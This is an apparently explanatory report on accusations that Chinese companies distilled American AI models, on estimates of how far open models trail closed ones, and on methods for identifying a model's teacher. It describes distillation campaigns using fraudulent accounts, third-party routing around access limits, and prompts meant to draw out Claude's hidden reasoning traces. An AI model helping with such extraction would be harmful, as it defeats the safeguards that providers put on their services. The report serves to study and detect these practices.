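In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes a disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and got around OpenAI's access restrictions by routing requests through third parties.

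The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), also from that February. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
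| Moonshot (Kimi models) | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce something like the reasoning trace that Anthropic's service hides. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Those grades could supply the reward for RL, in which case the student model would learn from Claude's judgement without copying its text.

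According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo in April accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of similar campaigns. The memo, as quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), concedes that the resulting models don't match the original's full performance, but warns that they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Gudibande and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about the chatbots of 2023.

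Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called the White House's claims groundless, Asia Times reports. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai reads the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

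### How much the finished models owe to a teacher

Evidence that a company collected a rival's outputs doesn't show how much its model gained from them. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but that several other factors, including their own innovation, are at least as important.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, describes practice as of August 2026. Lambert says text from a rival's model is mainly useful early on. A developer collects about a million prompts, obtains good answers with their reasoning, and uses SFT to teach the model its first reasoning habits. This helps most when the model is new to a field, such as research physics, where American models are far ahead. The developer then generates and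 filters more data and does a lot of RL. Lambert thinks distillation contributed more before developers scaled up RL, and that its share of final performance is still shrinking.

Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during RL, because it would cost too much for a modest gain. He acknowledges Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and others did something similar, but thinks the number of exchanges was too small to have had much effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are indeed few. MiniMax's 13 million are harder to dismiss, although a single agent task can take many exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, they would amount to 260,000 tasks.

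Lambert's claim is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it conflicts with the agencies, which describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. If he is right, the leading open models aren't imitation models in the way Alpaca and Vicuna are. They resemble the students in earlier experiments that received some SFT and then RL. Those students often did better outside the training domain than students trained by SFT alone.

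### Larger lags on private tests

In May 2026, a group of analysts estimated how far open-weight models trail *closed* ones, which are available only through their developer's service. They used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

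For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. At each threshold, they measured the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open model to do so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that no earlier model had reached. R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open model to cross some of them. Each of those crossings gives a lag of 4.3 months, which the analysts assigned to the date of R1's release. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once.

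This method measures how long open models took to reach each threshold after closed models did, which can be longer than the newest open model's lag behind the frontier. Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, had scored 40% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. It would have crossed some thresholds that closed models first reached about five months earlier and others they reached eight or nine months earlier. The method would count both lags, even though V4-Pro would have matched closed models only five months old.

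Some benchmarks had not been run on every important model, so the analysts also had to decide which threshold crossings to accept. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled it in several cases, always to include more data. The first model to cross a threshold often got a lucky score. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score and can make the lag look longer.

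#### Why the private lag might be longer

The analysts suspect that developers of open models leave some test questions in their training data, train their models to do well on the public tests, or both. Either practice would raise public scores even if the models did not imitate a rival. The analysts speculate that the lag is even longer on real work.

Some of the difference could come from how testers run the models. Several testers run the open models through third-party companies rather than Chinese developers' own services, to keep their questions secret. Those companies sometimes introduce faults that lower scores. Some "private" tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through developers' services during testing. Both kinds of exposure would tend to favour closed models and lengthen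 the measured lag.

The public and private tests also cover different subjects and kinds of task. The public group includes school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA), while the private group includes FrontierMath, the ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's tests of long tasks. Open models might do worse on the private group because its tasks are harder or less familiar, even if every question were public. When the analysts split the benchmarks by skill, reasoning tests showed the longest lag, but all three reasoning tests were private. The data therefore can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of subject and difficulty. A better comparison would use public and private questions of the same kind, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic.

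### Other estimates of the lag

Estimates from other groups are mostly closer to the public figure. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. A single model's score is much less certain than these averages. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3.

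*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. METR's test is one of the eight private benchmarks in the May analysis, so the lag measured on a private benchmark isn't always eight months or more.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on cyberattack skills. The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro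 matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model released seven months before V4-Pro.

The longer lag on the long task could arise because small errors compound or because a student struggles to combine skills it learned separately. But AISI considers this the weaker part of its evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped making progress, which fits either explanation.

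AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber skills was shrinking. The May analysis found that the lag was growing. Both findings could be right, since AISI tested only cyber skills and GLM-5.2 came out after the May analysis.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew only because it was measured again 29 days later. For R1, Raschka's lag at release was 130 days, the same as the 4.3 months in the May analysis.

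| Estimate | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 analysis | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| May 2026 analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | Merged index, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | METR's task lengths | 4.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 |

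The same difference in ability corresponds to a shorter lag in months when closed models are improving quickly, so the lag is a poor guide to how much less an open model can do.

### A model that beat its alleged teacher

Lebovic disputes the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the original. His test has ten scenarios built from security flaws his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws are not public, and a model gets a perfect score only if it finds and exploits the flaw by itself. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which some people allege were distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, both did better than Opus 4.6. The previous generation fits the White House's description better, since the large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public benchmarks but did very poorly on this test.

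A student can surpass its teacher by later learning from RL or other data, so the result is plausible even if the allegation is true. The test was also small and covered only one field. AISI's results were less favourable to the open models, with GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, only level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Closed models sometimes refuse to carry out attacks, so Opus 4.6's score may understate its skill. The newer closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1.

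The result is evidence about imitation only if GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, the two models were released only two months apart, which would have left little time to collect Opus's answers, train on them and then run RL.

### Why a lag can't isolate the effect of imitation

To measure the effect of imitation on a released model, we would need a second version trained the same way but without the rival's text. No such version of Kimi or GLM is available, so we can't calculate how much of either model's gap with its supposed teacher was closed by imitation. If we compare the model with its supposed teacher instead, any difference could have several other explanations.

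The most obvious alternative explanation for the gap is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times higher. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower on Epoch's index. A developer with so much less computing power might trail by that much even without copying anyone. Large developers of closed models probably also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

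High benchmark scores with disappointing performance in use are not a reliable sign that a model is an imitation, because training towards a test can produce the same pattern. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that developers can easily raise a public score by creating RL tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but they preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. They saw a similar mismatch between two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher but didn't give users a better experience.

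A long lag behind closed models is not evidence of imitation either. Anthropic and the US agencies directed their accusations at Chinese companies, but the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Raschka's comparison, Ergo trailed closed models by 175 days at release.

A more informative test would use Anthropic's account of which skills Moonshot and MiniMax targeted with their prompts. If imitation is responsible, the two companies' models should trail Claude least in those skills, which include programming and tool use, and most in skills the companies did not target. The May analysts compared broad types of skill but had too little data to draw conclusions. Even a clear pattern could have another cause, because a company that wants a good programming model will also direct its own data and RL towards programming.

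### Identifying a model's teacher

Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to identify a teacher from the student alone. They assumed that a student finds its teacher's writing more predictable after training than before. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

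score = earlier model's loss − student's loss

where both losses are averages per token on text by that candidate, and the earlier model is a version of the student from before the suspected distillation. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher. These invented figures show why the earlier model is necessary:

| Candidate | Earlier model's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
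| A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A is more likely than B to be the teacher, because the student's predictions improved over the earlier model's much more on A's text than on B's. The student still predicts B's text better than A's, but so did the earlier model, perhaps because B's text is simple.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students on the outputs of three known teachers, and the method identified the right teacher among four candidates every time. Without the earlier model, the student's loss alone never identified two of the three teachers. As few as 32 training examples could be enough to identify a teacher. The researchers had excluded five other students that imitation did not improve, so these results don't cover students that imitation harmed.

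They then tested seven released models whose developers had disclosed training them on R1's outputs. The method picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for all seven models, but it never picked R1 when they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. Most commercial developers hide their models' traces, so the method may miss the teachers named in the accusations.

Deciding whether any of the candidates taught a model is harder than picking the most likely one. It requires a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be. A threshold chosen on the 19 small students gave the right decision in 85.5% of cases with those students but only 53.6% of cases with the released models, where guessing would give 50%. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using six of the released students and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each student, accuracy rose to 92.9%.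 This result shows only that the method can recognise another student of R1. In the controlled experiments, accuracy fell to 60.5% when the threshold was tested on a teacher that hadn't been used to set it.

They also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 was clearly the top candidate. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, the better teacher in Guha and colleagues' experiment was partly trained on the worse one's outputs. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top of the candidates for R1's own teacher. Like o1, R1 also tended to use unusual characters. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The group describes these findings as preliminary.

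The method assumes that a model has one teacher and that SFT is the last stage of its training. According to Lambert, SFT on a rival's text comes early and a lot of other training follows, so the method's success on models openly distilled from R1 is weak evidence that it would work on Kimi or GLM.

### Released students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek distilled small models from R1, so their teacher is known. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models with their base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. One set of tests included tasks such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative after someone had altered its wording to mislead the model. The Llama model's score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after distillation, and the Qwen model's score also fell sharply.

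The Llama student didn't copy this weakness from its teacher, since R1 scored 67.2. The student lost 54 points on a skill that both its base model and its teacher had, so it closed about −530% of the gap between them. DeepSeek's students became known for their results on benchmarks that mostly test mathematics and programming, which would not have revealed such a loss.

Deniz and colleagues blame the use of only the teacher's text for training. They argue that this made the student too confident in the teacher's exact wording, so small changes to a question could change its answer, and that on-policy training would have prevented this. As evidence, they gave the models 50 altered sentences and compared each student's internal activations with its base model's at the end of the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the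 R1 students scored 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. Cogito models, trained from the same two base models, scored 0.83 and 0.53. Cogito's developers used a different distillation method, which Deniz and colleagues say includes on-policy correction.

Guessing would score at least a third on these questions, so unreadable answers may explain at least part of the fall, as with some of the mathematics students in earlier experiments. The internal comparison doesn't rule this out, because at the end of the prompt an R1 student is about to begin a reasoning trace, while its base model is about to answer. Their internal states should therefore differ even if both understand the sentence equally well. Testing the same models on the unaltered sentences would help show how much robustness the student lost.

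The Cogito students kept far more of their robustness. The Llama student lost a moderate amount, and the Qwen student did better than its base model. Distillation therefore doesn't always cause this kind of damage. But the two series also differ in their training data and teachers, so we can't conclude from this comparison that on-policy correction caused the difference.
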